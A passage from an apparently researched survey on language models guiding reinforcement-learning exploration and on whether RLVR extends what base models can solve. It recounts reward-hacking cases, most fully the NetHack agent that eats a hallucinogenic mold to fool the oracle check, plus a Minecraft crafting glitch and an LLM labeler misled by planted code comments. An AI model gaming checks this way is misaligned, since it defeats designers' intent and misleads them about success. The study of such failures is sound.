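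The kitchen comparison is less even. There the language model invented the tasks and wrote the conditions for checking them, while the other two methods drew random tasks that could require up to ten conditions in sequence. Each method's score counted only tasks that it had sampled. Some of OMNI's lead may therefore reflect easier tasks rather than more interesting ones. (A successor, OMNI-EPIC, has the model write whole environments as well.)

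In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did almost as well as a version whose judgements of what is interesting always matched the researchers' own definition. The model learned to treat collecting seven pieces of wood as much like collecting six, which most people would accept, although nobody surveyed them. Zhang and colleagues expect any such model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimizes against it, and they propose correcting it with human feedback. OMNI itself puts little optimization pressure on the model's judgements, because the agent can't increase its reward by making a task look interesting, and it still has to complete the task.

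In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) show that a boring task can be the right one to practice. They point out that past progress provides no way to choose among tasks the agent has never completed, and that it doesn't account for how learning one task helps with another. They take 256 goals in Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter, and before training ask a language model which goals would help the agent learn which others, and which skills would indicate that the agent is ready to attempt a goal. The program turns the answers into weighted links between goals and combines them with the agent's measured success as training proceeds.

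For example, the readiness of a goal m is:

f(m) = E(∅, m) + Σ E(s, m) · P(s)

Here P(s) is the agent's current success rate on another goal s, E(s, m) is the weight the language model gives to s as evidence that the agent is ready for m, and E(∅, m) is the weight it gives to m being learnable from scratch. The weights sum to one, so if the model puts all the weight for "have 64 wood" on "have 32 wood", the agent's readiness for the larger goal equals its success rate on the smaller one.

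The method made a large difference when the researchers cared about a single target:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended with similar success rates, but the new method reached that level faster. Agents that practiced only the target did not succeed on any of the four.

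In the best run on the wood target, the agent spent much of its early practice collecting smaller amounts of wood. OMNI would probably have classed these tasks as boring repetitions and cut their weight by a factor of a thousand. What people consider worth practicing depends on the purpose, and a prior that works well for choosing varied tasks can give too little weight to tasks that prepare the agent for a harder one.

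The gains were smaller when all 256 goals mattered equally. An agent restricted to basic actions learned slightly faster but reached about the same final level. An agent that could reuse learned behaviors as subroutines reached an average success rate of 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone. When Pappalardo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the links between goals, some of the benefit in the single-target experiments remained. But in successful runs on two of the targets, the shuffled links still happened to favor a real prerequisite.

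All these methods determine what the agent should attempt, but the agent still works out its movements by trial and error. Even when it practices a very human list of tasks, it may complete them in ways that no person would.

### Suggesting actions

A language model can also suggest the actions themselves. In *ExploRLLM*, Ma, Luijkx and colleagues (2024) did this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up letters from a table and put them in colored bowls. GPT-4 wrote several candidate programs for controlling the robot, and the researchers kept the one that succeeded most often. At each step of training, the robot followed this program with probability ε and otherwise followed its own policy. It learned from both kinds of action. This is off-policy learning, in which the learner uses actions that its current policy did not choose.

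With ε at 20%, the robot placed a single letter correctly in 86% of test episodes, while the GPT-4 program alone succeeded in 60%. Without suggestions, the average was 56%, but results varied widely because only some runs learned the task. When the robot had to sort all the letters by color, the success rate was 70% with suggestions and 38% for the program alone, and no run without suggestions converged. Suggestions stopped helping when ε exceeded 50%, because the robot got too little practice with its own policy and training became slow and unstable.

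The robot learned to depart from the program's suggestions when picking up the letter O. The program aimed for the middle of the letter, where there is nothing to grip. But it chose positions at random around that point, and the reward depended on success rather than on following the program, so the robot could learn to pick up the O by its rim. Ma and colleagues report that training corrected such position errors but had difficulty correcting rarer mistakes in the overall plan.

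Unlike in ELLM, where the model's suggestions determine the reward, here they determine only some of the agent's attempts, and the agent learns which ones to repeat from the task's own reward. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, prove a result about GuidedSAC, a method that works this way. In GuidedSAC, one language model reviews recent behavior and decides whether to intervene, and another writes code that adjusts the agent's actions.

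The proof's main condition is that, from every state, the mixture of the agent's behavior and the guidance must earn at least as much expected future reward as the agent would alone. If this holds, the agent converges to the optimal policy for the task, even if the guidance itself is not optimal. The paper argues that the condition is reasonable because the system can stop intervening once the agent does well, but a language model has to judge when that is.

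The theorem counts against the optimistic claim because it implies that, given enough training, human-plausible suggestions affect how quickly the agent reaches the best policy but not what that policy is. The agent will still learn the best policy even if no person would think of it. Real training stops short of the optimum, so early suggestions may have a lasting effect on the agent's behavior, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

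GuidedSAC earned the highest reward in four simple environments, including blackjack and a grid world with a cliff. In two of them, the language model wrote the optimal policy at the start. These are classic exercises that may well have been in the model's training text, so the results don't show how useful its suggestions would be on an unfamiliar problem.

### Restricting the agent to sensible actions

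Suggestions constrain an agent if it can't refuse them. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a system, SGRL, that works this way. A language model writes a reusable program that proposes goals and ranks them by priority, so the system doesn't have to query the model constantly. A language model also selects the actions relevant to each goal, and a mask blocks the others.

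By the paper's formula, the mask has no effect at the very start of training, tightens until 40% of the way through, then loosens and disappears for the last fifth. Qi and colleagues compared this schedule with stricter and looser versions on Craftax-Classic, a faster copy of Crafter. The score averages the success rates for all 22 achievements, giving extra weight to the rare ones.

| Version of SGRL | Score after 10 million steps |
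|---|---|
| Mask on a schedule | 43.9% |
| No mask | 40.0% |
| Mask always on | 38.5% |
| Mask on a schedule, goals without priorities | 35.3% |

The agent with the permanent mask learned well at first but then fell behind even the agent with no mask. Qi and colleagues suggest that relying too much on the language model led it to settle for a worse policy. The gap between the two agents is small, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep an agent within the behavior a language model rates as sensible. In this experiment, a permanent restriction lowered performance, so a developer who wanted the highest score would remove it before training ended.

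Some newer advisers also depend less on human text than the term "language model" suggests. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2026 system that fine-tunes a language model on routes computed by A*, a standard search algorithm, then weighs the model's advice against the agent's policy according to uncertainty. The advice therefore reflects the computed routes as well as human writing.

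### Does anyone measure how humanlike the result is?

The main results for these systems measure performance. Pappalardo and colleagues report success rates, as does *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), which still uses ELLM as a baseline for robot manipulation. Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *Exploring Beyond Curiosity Rewards*, say their method leads agents to "human-meaningful behaviors", but the advantage they highlight is that it learns from less experience than earlier curiosity methods.

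Qi and colleagues include human experts in one comparison, but only as a reference for performance. After 5 million steps, SGRL's reward of 13.0 looks close to the experts' 14.3. The gap is wider on the score that gives more weight to rare achievements, where SGRL reached 33.8% and the experts 50.5%. How close the agent comes to human performance therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure covers how it plays.

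Du and colleagues come closest to measuring directly whether the agent's behavior is humanlike. By one measure, their table of rewarded goals, about a third of what ELLM reinforced was not humanlike. A second measure comes from their experiment in Housekeep, a simulated home in which a robot must put misplaced objects where they belong. The correct places come from a survey of people, so the success rate measures agreement with human opinion. The language model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place, and the robot earned reward for acting on the answers.

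The model rejected wrong places with an accuracy above 87% in all four rooms, but its accuracy at recognizing right ones ranged from 50% to 87.5%. Some of its errors were debatable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. During exploration, ELLM matched the human arrangement more often than the novelty methods in three of the four rooms, and it did much better in the two where the model's answers were most accurate.

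This is evidence that a language model can steer a learner toward outcomes people would choose, at least in a task designed to need common sense. However, the score depends only on where the objects end up, so a robot that carried the vase by a bizarre route would score the same as one that moved like a person. A direct test would compare the agent's choices with those of people in the same situations, as the alchemy study did for language models playing on their own.

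## Language models that score what the agent does

ELLM rewards only goals that a language model has named beforehand, so its agent received no reward for making a wooden pickaxe. Another design lets the agent do anything and then has a language model rate what happened.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tried this on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The player fights monsters, collects items and descends through levels whose layout changes with every game. Between 10% and 20% of NetHack's screens show a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." The language model judged only these messages and had no access to the map or control over the agent's moves.

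### Turning preferences into a reward

In the first phase, Llama 2 70B compared messages in pairs. Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million observations, which they had collected from agents trained to maximize the game score. For each pair, the language model wrote out background knowledge about NetHack, analyzed both messages and chose the one that suggested more progress, or neither. The prompt included a hint to favor agents that raise their score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold or taking the stairs down.

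The researchers could have asked for a score instead of a comparison. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains that a language model's direct score may reliably detect success but often misses finer differences between states.

The second phase turned the choices into numbers. A small network read a message m and produced a reward r(m). A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the rewards of two messages into the probability that the language model prefers a to b:

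P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If "The door opens" has a reward of 2 and "It's solid stone" has a reward of 0, this probability is 88%. Training adjusted the network to minimize the average loss over all pairs, where the loss for one pair is:

- −log P(a ≻ b) if the language model chose a
- −log P(b ≻ a) if it chose b
- −½ [log P(a ≻ b) + log P(b ≻ a)] if it chose neither, which is lowest when the two rewards are equal

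In the third phase, a new agent played NetHack and learned from this reward, either alone or added to the game's own. The program first corrected the reward for repetition:

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and β was 3. The reward for a message's second appearance is therefore an eighth of the reward for its first, and the reward for its tenth is a thousandth. Without this correction, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with armor and weapons that it had no available actions to use.

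The threshold ε was the median reward, so every message in the lower half earned zero. This filtered out noise from the language model's mistakes. It also meant the agent didn't lose reward for doing something the language model rated low.

### Longer lives and fewer dead pets

The agent trained on the language model's reward alone achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call anticipatory rewards. The agent receives a reward as soon as it sees the message that a door has opened, whatever lies behind the door, whereas an agent trained only on the score needs many games to learn that opening doors tends to raise the score later.

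The score still influenced this result indirectly, because the messages came from agents trained on it and the prompt listed ways to raise it. The agent performed well even without this hint, but it scored significantly higher with it.

The agents also played differently. The agent trained on the score quickly descended to deeper levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous. The agent trained on the language model's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer. Klissarov and colleagues describe its behavior as closer to a human player's, though they compared the agents with each other and not with people.

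Their most striking evidence concerns the pet that accompanies the player from the start. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters the agent could have killed for points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, while the agent trained only on the language model's reward did so in 33.4% (±25 percentage points). Most people wouldn't kill the pet, so this supports the optimistic claim.

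But the reward gave the agent little reason to spare the pet. Messages about kicking the kitten were among the lowest rated, and the threshold turned those low ratings into zeros. The harmless message that the player had swapped places with the kitten also ranked near the bottom. Much of the improvement may come from removing the game's incentive to kill the pet.

The language model's rankings also changed with its instructions. When Klissarov and colleagues used a prompt that favored combat, the confirmation message for attacking the little dog ranked much higher. Prompts still gave them useful control over the agent's broad aims. Compared with a prompt without hints, a request for gold led the agent to collect 106% more gold, and a request for combat led to 150% more kills.

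### Hallucinating the oracle

The hardest task in the study was to find the oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching her and nothing for getting close. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. An agent trained on the game's reward and the language model's together succeeded about 30% of the time. (Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, put the figure at 40%.)

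When Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appears. This is a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the agent hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
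4. Wait while the hallucination makes the monster look like one creature after another, until it looks like the oracle.

The program that checked for success looked for a nearby character with the oracle's appearance, so it declared the task complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition," meaning that two rewards that lead to aligned behavior separately can lead to misaligned behavior together. An agent trained only on the oracle reward didn't find the trick, because it never became competent enough to earn that reward. With both rewards, the agent learned to survive and fight from the language model's reward, and the oracle reward gave it a particular reason to stand peacefully beside a monster.

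The reward weights gave the agent a very strong incentive to use the trick. Under the settings listed in the paper, completing the task counted for 500 (a reward of 50 multiplied by 10), while a new message rated two standard deviations above average counted for 0.2. Once the agent had found the trick by chance, it lost a negligible amount of reward by leaving a monster alive.

The oracle reward was less reliable than its name suggests, because its check was faulty from the start. The agent trained on it alone looked harmless only because it never got far enough to exploit the fault. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' suggestion that the language model's reward made the search more powerful, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. On this reading, the human-like prior helped the agent reach a loophole that already existed.

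An obvious remedy is to fix the check, and Klissarov and colleagues tried this. In an appendix, they describe a version of the task in which success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating. An agent trained on both rewards could still solve this version, although less often. So the method could find the intended solution, but in the original task the agent had learned the trick instead.

Rewording the prompt also removed the trick. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with much the same meaning, in which they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which was more likely to show improvement, and invited comments on uncertainty. With the resulting reward, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. But the rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximize the score.

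This makes the agent's behavior hard to predict from its prompt. Both prompts express the same human common sense, and a person reading them would have no reason to expect that one would lead the agent to search for the oracle and the other to take a hallucinogen. Using a larger language model would not necessarily prevent this. Agents succeeded at the oracle task much more consistently with Llama 2 70B as the judge than with the 13B or 7B versions, but if they used the same trick, the larger model led to more hallucinated oracles.

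The judge rated events one at a time, without access to the whole plan. It gave high ratings to many of the kinds of events in the routine. Messages about killing monsters and messages offering the player a corpse to eat were both near the top of its ranking. It was not asked whether a hallucinated oracle should count. A language model can therefore judge every event much as a person would and still not limit the policy that a separate optimizer builds from those events.

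The trick stayed within what people can conceive, in the sense that an experienced NetHack player could probably have thought of it and anyone who sees it can recognize it as cheating. But it surprised the people who designed the reward, so the human-like judge didn't help them anticipate the agent's behavior.

### Later systems

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed Motif's need for messages collected in advance. Their system, ONI, trains the agent while a language model labels messages from the agent's own games. In one run of two billion steps, Llama 3.1 8B labeled about 810,000 messages, or roughly 0.04% of the observations. A version that learned to classify messages as helpful or unhelpful matched Motif on every task except the oracle task.

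Zheng and colleagues kept the original oracle task but noted that agents can cheat at it, so the reported success rates don't distinguish real oracles from hallucinated ones. Unlike the Motif experiments, theirs showed no significant benefit from a larger judge on either the oracle task or the score when they replaced Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from the language model's understanding. They adapted a cruder method from ELLM, which compared the words in each message with the words in a description of the goal. With the same correction for repetition, this method performed about as well as Motif and ONI on the ordinary tasks, but it failed completely on the three tasks where they tried it without the correction. In the Motif study, an agent that received the same basic reward for every message made no meaningful progress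 towards the oracle. The agent seems to need some information about which messages matter, but on these tasks a simple comparison of words could provide it.

The language model did matter when the instructions included a prohibition. Zheng and colleagues asked for one agent that collected gold without killing monsters and another that killed monsters without collecting gold. The word-matching method produced two nearly identical agents, presumably because both instructions mention gold and monsters. With ONI, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

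*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to images. GPT-4 compared pairs of pictures from an environment and chose the more interesting one, and a network learned a reward from its choices. The agent also learned a model of its environment, so it could estimate how interesting a situation would be before reaching it. In a simplified NetHack, it picked up keys and opened locked doors more often than an agent that explored only by seeking uncertainty. With a simulated robot arm at a desk, it interacted with most of the objects more than the uncertainty-seeking agent did, which mostly stretched its arm.

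However, GPT-4's preferences weren't enough on their own. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key and open a chest, which ended the episode. Standing at the chest with the key already counted as interesting, so an agent trained only on the reward from those preferences often carried the key to the chest and lingered there without opening it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that severe misalignment of this kind can result from a reward that even slightly conflates reaching a goal with being in a good position to reach it. In the example, an agent that completes its goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step. Anticipatory rewards carry this risk by design. Motif's correction for repetition should reduce it, since the same message soon earns almost nothing.

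SENSEI uses a different correction. It trains several networks to predict what will happen next and adds a bonus where their predictions disagree:

exploration reward = interest + β × disagreement

The weight β is larger when the agent is already somewhere interesting. The agent therefore goes to the chest, which GPT-4's preferences favor, and then tries unfamiliar actions there, including opening it. Combining the two rewards works better than using either alone, but it depends on letting the agent take actions that GPT-4's human-like preferences didn't specifically favor.

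*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) compares Motif with a system that relies less on the language model. The model proposes concepts for planning, such as a new type of object or action, and the system keeps a concept only if plans that use it achieve more goals when the agent carries them out. What this agent learned transferred better to new tasks than what Motif learned. But the test was designed around building reusable concepts, which wasn't Motif's purpose, so it is weak evidence about which method explores better in general.

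A language model that scores an agent can also be misled by the text it reads. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments to simple code claiming that the puzzle needed advanced skills, and the second model copied those claims into its labels. The error here was in the language model's own judgement, whereas in the oracle task the language model's ratings stayed reasonable and the agent exploited a faulty program.

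### A policy that starts from human behavior

A defender of the optimistic claim could reply that Motif is the wrong test, because its agent started from random weights and the language model influenced only the reward. Nothing made the agent's first attempts resemble a person's, so we shouldn't be surprised that its final strategy didn't either. The agents in ONI and SENSEI also had no pretrained policy. On this view, the prior can keep behavior human-plausible only if it is in the policy itself, where it determines which actions the agent tries.

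The reply is fair, but an earlier Minecraft experiment suggests that such a prior isn't always enough. Dharna and colleagues recount how OpenAI researchers pretrained a network on online videos of people playing until it could imitate their keyboard and mouse use. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to obtain a diamond, with rewards for items along the way. This prior came from video rather than text, but it was in the policy.

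The agent found that if a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, a glitch makes the item appear to be in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The item is useless, but the reward program counted it, so the agent learned to collect phantom crafting tables. It couldn't make a wooden pickaxe without a real one. The glitch takes two ordinary actions in quick succession, so a policy that imitates people could probably stumble on it easily.

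A stronger prior for the right skills did help. The researchers also trained a version that specialized in the first few minutes of human games, when players nearly always make a crafting table and simple tools. This version didn't come to rely on the glitch during reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to its already knowing how to make real tools, which lead to larger rewards later. If they are right, the human prior protected the agent by helping it earn more reward from legitimate play than from the glitch, and would protect it less on a task where the glitch earned more.

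## What a pretrained policy can discover by sampling from itself

In RLVR, the language model is the agent and learns only from answers it samples itself. Whether it discovers a particular answer therefore depends partly on how likely it is to produce that answer and how many samples it draws.

### The odds of a lucky sample

If a policy shows some behavior with probability p on each attempt, a single attempt misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is therefore:

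1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so only the product of p and N matters. With a million samples, the chances are:

| Probability per attempt | Chance of at least one in a million samples |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Almost certain |
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1% |
| 10⁻¹² | One in a million |

The cutoff for how rare a behavior can be and still turn up is fairly sharp, and it shifts with the number of samples. Ten million samples reach behaviors about ten times rarer than one million do, so how far a prior confines exploration depends on how much sampling the run does.

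The number of chances also depends on how many problems a behavior works on, so sampling is much better at finding general shortcuts than insights specific to one problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 mathematics problems. Each training step sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems, so 450 steps produced 460,800 answers, or about 230 per problem. An idea that solves only one problem could usefully appear in only about 230 of those answers, while a trick that works on every problem, such as exploiting a flaw in the grader, could appear in any of them. If each has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per answer, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 0.2% for the idea and 99% for the trick.

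GRPO gives a rare success a lot of weight because it divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38.

The formula treats p as fixed, but training on other problems can raise or lower it before the policy samples the behavior, as it could for singing at the locked door. Much of the dispute over whether RLVR teaches anything new is about how large these changes in p are.

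### Counting the problems a model can solve

Researchers usually measure a model's reach with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so they draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose two of ten answers are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 56 of them include no correct answer, so the estimate is 78%. The score is the average of these estimates over all the problems.

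Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k gives nearly full credit for a problem the model solves only occasionally, so it comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on problems ranging from grade-school exercises to AIME, a hard competition for high-school students. The starting models for programming and images had already had some post-training. The largest k was typically 128, 256 or 1,024.

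The trained models won at k = 1, and the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The run on 2,000 problems shows the same pattern developing during training:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
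|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end, the model answered new problems correctly almost three times as often, but it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 when given 256 attempts at each. The last 300 steps don't seem worthwhile, because they raised accuracy on new problems by three points but lowered pass@256 by more than four.

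Yue and colleagues describe the reversal as consistent across benchmarks, which is slightly too strong. When they compared six RLVR algorithms, all six trained models scored above the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and three did so on the new problems from the table's source. The differences were at most 1.2 points, so "match or overtake" is a fair description of the base models' results.

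Results on individual problems are more informative than the averages. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. In a published subset of a programming test, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also tried raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, and drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8. Each change helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large k.

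Distillation, in which a model learns from answers that a stronger model wrote, did raise the whole curve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k tested. The network could evidently represent better solutions than it was likely to find by sampling from itself.

### How familiar is a familiar solution?

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

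perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean it gave the tokens lower probability. For two AIME problems, researchers drew 16 answers from a trained model and measured their perplexity under the base model. The values fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained model was producing text that was already fairly likely under the base model.

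Two problems are a small sample, and averaging over tokens can hide a very unlikely step. Suppose the base model gives a probability of one in a million to one token in a 1,000-token solution, the token that starts the decisive idea. The solution's perplexity is only 1.4% higher than if that token had been certain, so it can be low even if the base model would almost never produce the idea. The measurement is good evidence that the trained model writes in a style familiar to the base model, but weaker evidence that the base model could easily have sampled the key steps.

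### The leash

Strictly defined, the base model's support is the set of outputs to which it assigns more than zero probability. The argument that training stays inside this support is simplest under that definition, because the policy can never sample anything outside the set.

This proves very little for language models, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. Every finite answer is therefore inside the support, including proofs that nobody has found. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) use a more practical version in *The Invisible Leash?*. They count a problem as accessible if the model's chance of solving it exceeds some threshold, and they estimate this by checking whether at least one of n samples succeeds.

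They also work out what training would do under ideal conditions. The reward is 1 or 0, the starting model stays fixed as the reference, and an optimizer finds the exact best policy for each question separately, trading reward against KL divergence from that reference. If the starting model answers correctly with probability c, the best policy does so with probability:

c′ = Bc / (1 − c + Bc)

B is a factor of at least 1 that grows as the penalty for moving away weakens. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by B. A model that is right 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, so B = 9 brings it to 50%. Every correct answer becomes more likely by the same factor, so common solutions stay common relative to rare ones.

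Under these conditions pass@k can never fall. When trained models can no longer solve problems that the pretrained model could, the cause must therefore be something the ideal case leaves out, such as limited sampling or the use of one network for all questions.

An invented example shows how training a shared network could raise its accuracy while reducing the share of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model has two methods and can't tell which one a problem needs. Method A solves 70% of problems and method B solves the other 30%. At first the model tries A nine times out of ten, so its accuracy is 66%, and within 64 attempts it solves practically everything. Training rewards A more often, until the model tries it 99.9% of the time. Accuracy, the measure it was trained on, rises to 70%. But the model now has only a 6% chance of solving a problem that needs B in 64 attempts,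 so pass@64, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, drops to 72%.

Such losses do occur, though Wu and colleagues caution that their comparisons can't identify which part of a training recipe caused them. They sorted questions by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither produced a correct answer. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per question in most mathematics comparisons and up to 16,384 on some other tasks.

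| Trained model | Both solved | Gained by training | Lost in training | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics, 256 answers) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models in the comparison. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, since two batches of samples from the same model would also disagree about a few hard questions. Chance could easily explain Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not a result of 48 gains and 175 losses.

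Training can also make the policy's wording more varied while its answers become less varied. The average entropy of ProRL's next-token predictions rose, but the entropy of its final answers on mathematics tests fell from 1.30 to 0.66, roughly equivalent to going from an even split among 3.7 answers to an even split among 1.9. A designer who monitors only token-level entropy could conclude that the policy is still exploring when it has nearly settled on its answers.

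Training also made some solutions less likely. Wu and colleagues took answers by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to AIME problems that neither the starting model nor ProRL could solve. The perplexity of these answers rose from 8.8 under the starting model to 14.9 under ProRL.

Wu and colleagues found a result similar to the distillation one. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR and another to imitate worked solutions to the same problems. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RLVR copy solved 41% and the imitation copy solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the RLVR copy solved 55%, fewer than the base model's 63% and the imitation copy's 67%.

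### Cheap grades, expensive samples

Foster and colleagues prove that, at least in a simplified setting, a cleverer method of exploration can't always make up for a weak base model. Their proof separates the number of answers the learner samples from the number it sends to be graded, two quantities that are easy to confuse.

Their difficult case has a single prompt and one hidden high-reward response, which the base model gives a low probability. An algorithm can search through parameter settings for a policy that favors the response, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters, or it can sample from the base model until the response appears. Sampling takes about C attempts on average, where C is the coverage ratio from the text-game example, the response's probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the base model.

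The theorem covers any algorithm that works on all problems of this type. Unless it grades at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs is at least proportional to the smallest of these:

C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)

Here d is the number of parameters and β is the weight of the KL penalty in the learner's objective. The middle term appears because a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the base model, which makes that policy easier to find. C matters most when d is large and the penalty is weak.

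Grades are another matter. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs relatively few of them even when coverage is poor:

1. It samples pairs of answers from the base model and compares their features, the numbers that describe each answer.
2. If a pair differs in a way that the pairs already collected don't cover, the algorithm has both answers graded. Otherwise it moves on without grading them.
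3. It fits an estimate of the reward to the grades.
4. It samples more answers from the base model, favors those with a high estimated reward, has some of them graded, and refits the estimate. Where the collection gives no basis for an estimate, it ignores the estimate.

The number of samples still grows with C, as the theorem requires, but the number of graded pairs stays bounded no matter how many samples the algorithm draws. This helps when each grade takes an expert hours, but not when the right idea almost never appears among the samples.

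Foster and colleagues also show that exploring one step at a time can be far more efficient if the best policy also has a suitable token-by-token form. In the game with ten steps and a one-half chance of the correct action at each, the ratio is 1,024 for the whole sequence but only 2 for any one step. A learner can take advantage of the smaller ratio if it can return to a partial answer and try different continuations.

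These results apply to policies that adjust only the weights on a fixed set of features, which is like training only the last layer of a network. The lower bound also concerns the worst case, in which only sampling the hidden response gives any clue to what it is. Real problems resemble one another, so practice on one can raise the chance of solving another.

### Reaching further

ProRL is the most direct challenge to the view that RLVR only brings out abilities the starting model already has. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time on varied tasks, with a KL penalty whose reference model was periodically replaced. The paper argues that earlier studies mostly used mathematics and programming, on which the starting models had already been trained heavily, and that RLVR can extend a model's abilities on less familiar tasks. It reports tasks that the starting model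 never solved, however many times it was sampled, and that the trained model always solved.

Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on the paper by Wu and colleagues, which tested the claim with far more samples. Its results differ from task to task:

| Task | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts tested | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice problems | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
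| Coloring graphs with 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the dice problems, the starting model solved none within four attempts, about half within 1,024, and all of them within 8,192. A researcher who stopped at 1,024 would have reported that training created a new ability. Graph coloring seems to be heading the same way, since the starting model's success rate rose from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096.

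Boxnet is better evidence for ProRL. There, ProRL's lead over the starting model grew from 7 points at one attempt to 15 at 16,384. On a set of one-dimensional pattern puzzles, ProRL still led by 11 points at 2,048 attempts, the most that Wu and colleagues report for that task. These tasks require answers in a strict format, but the researchers repaired many badly formatted answers before grading, so it is less likely that the starting model lost only because of formatting.

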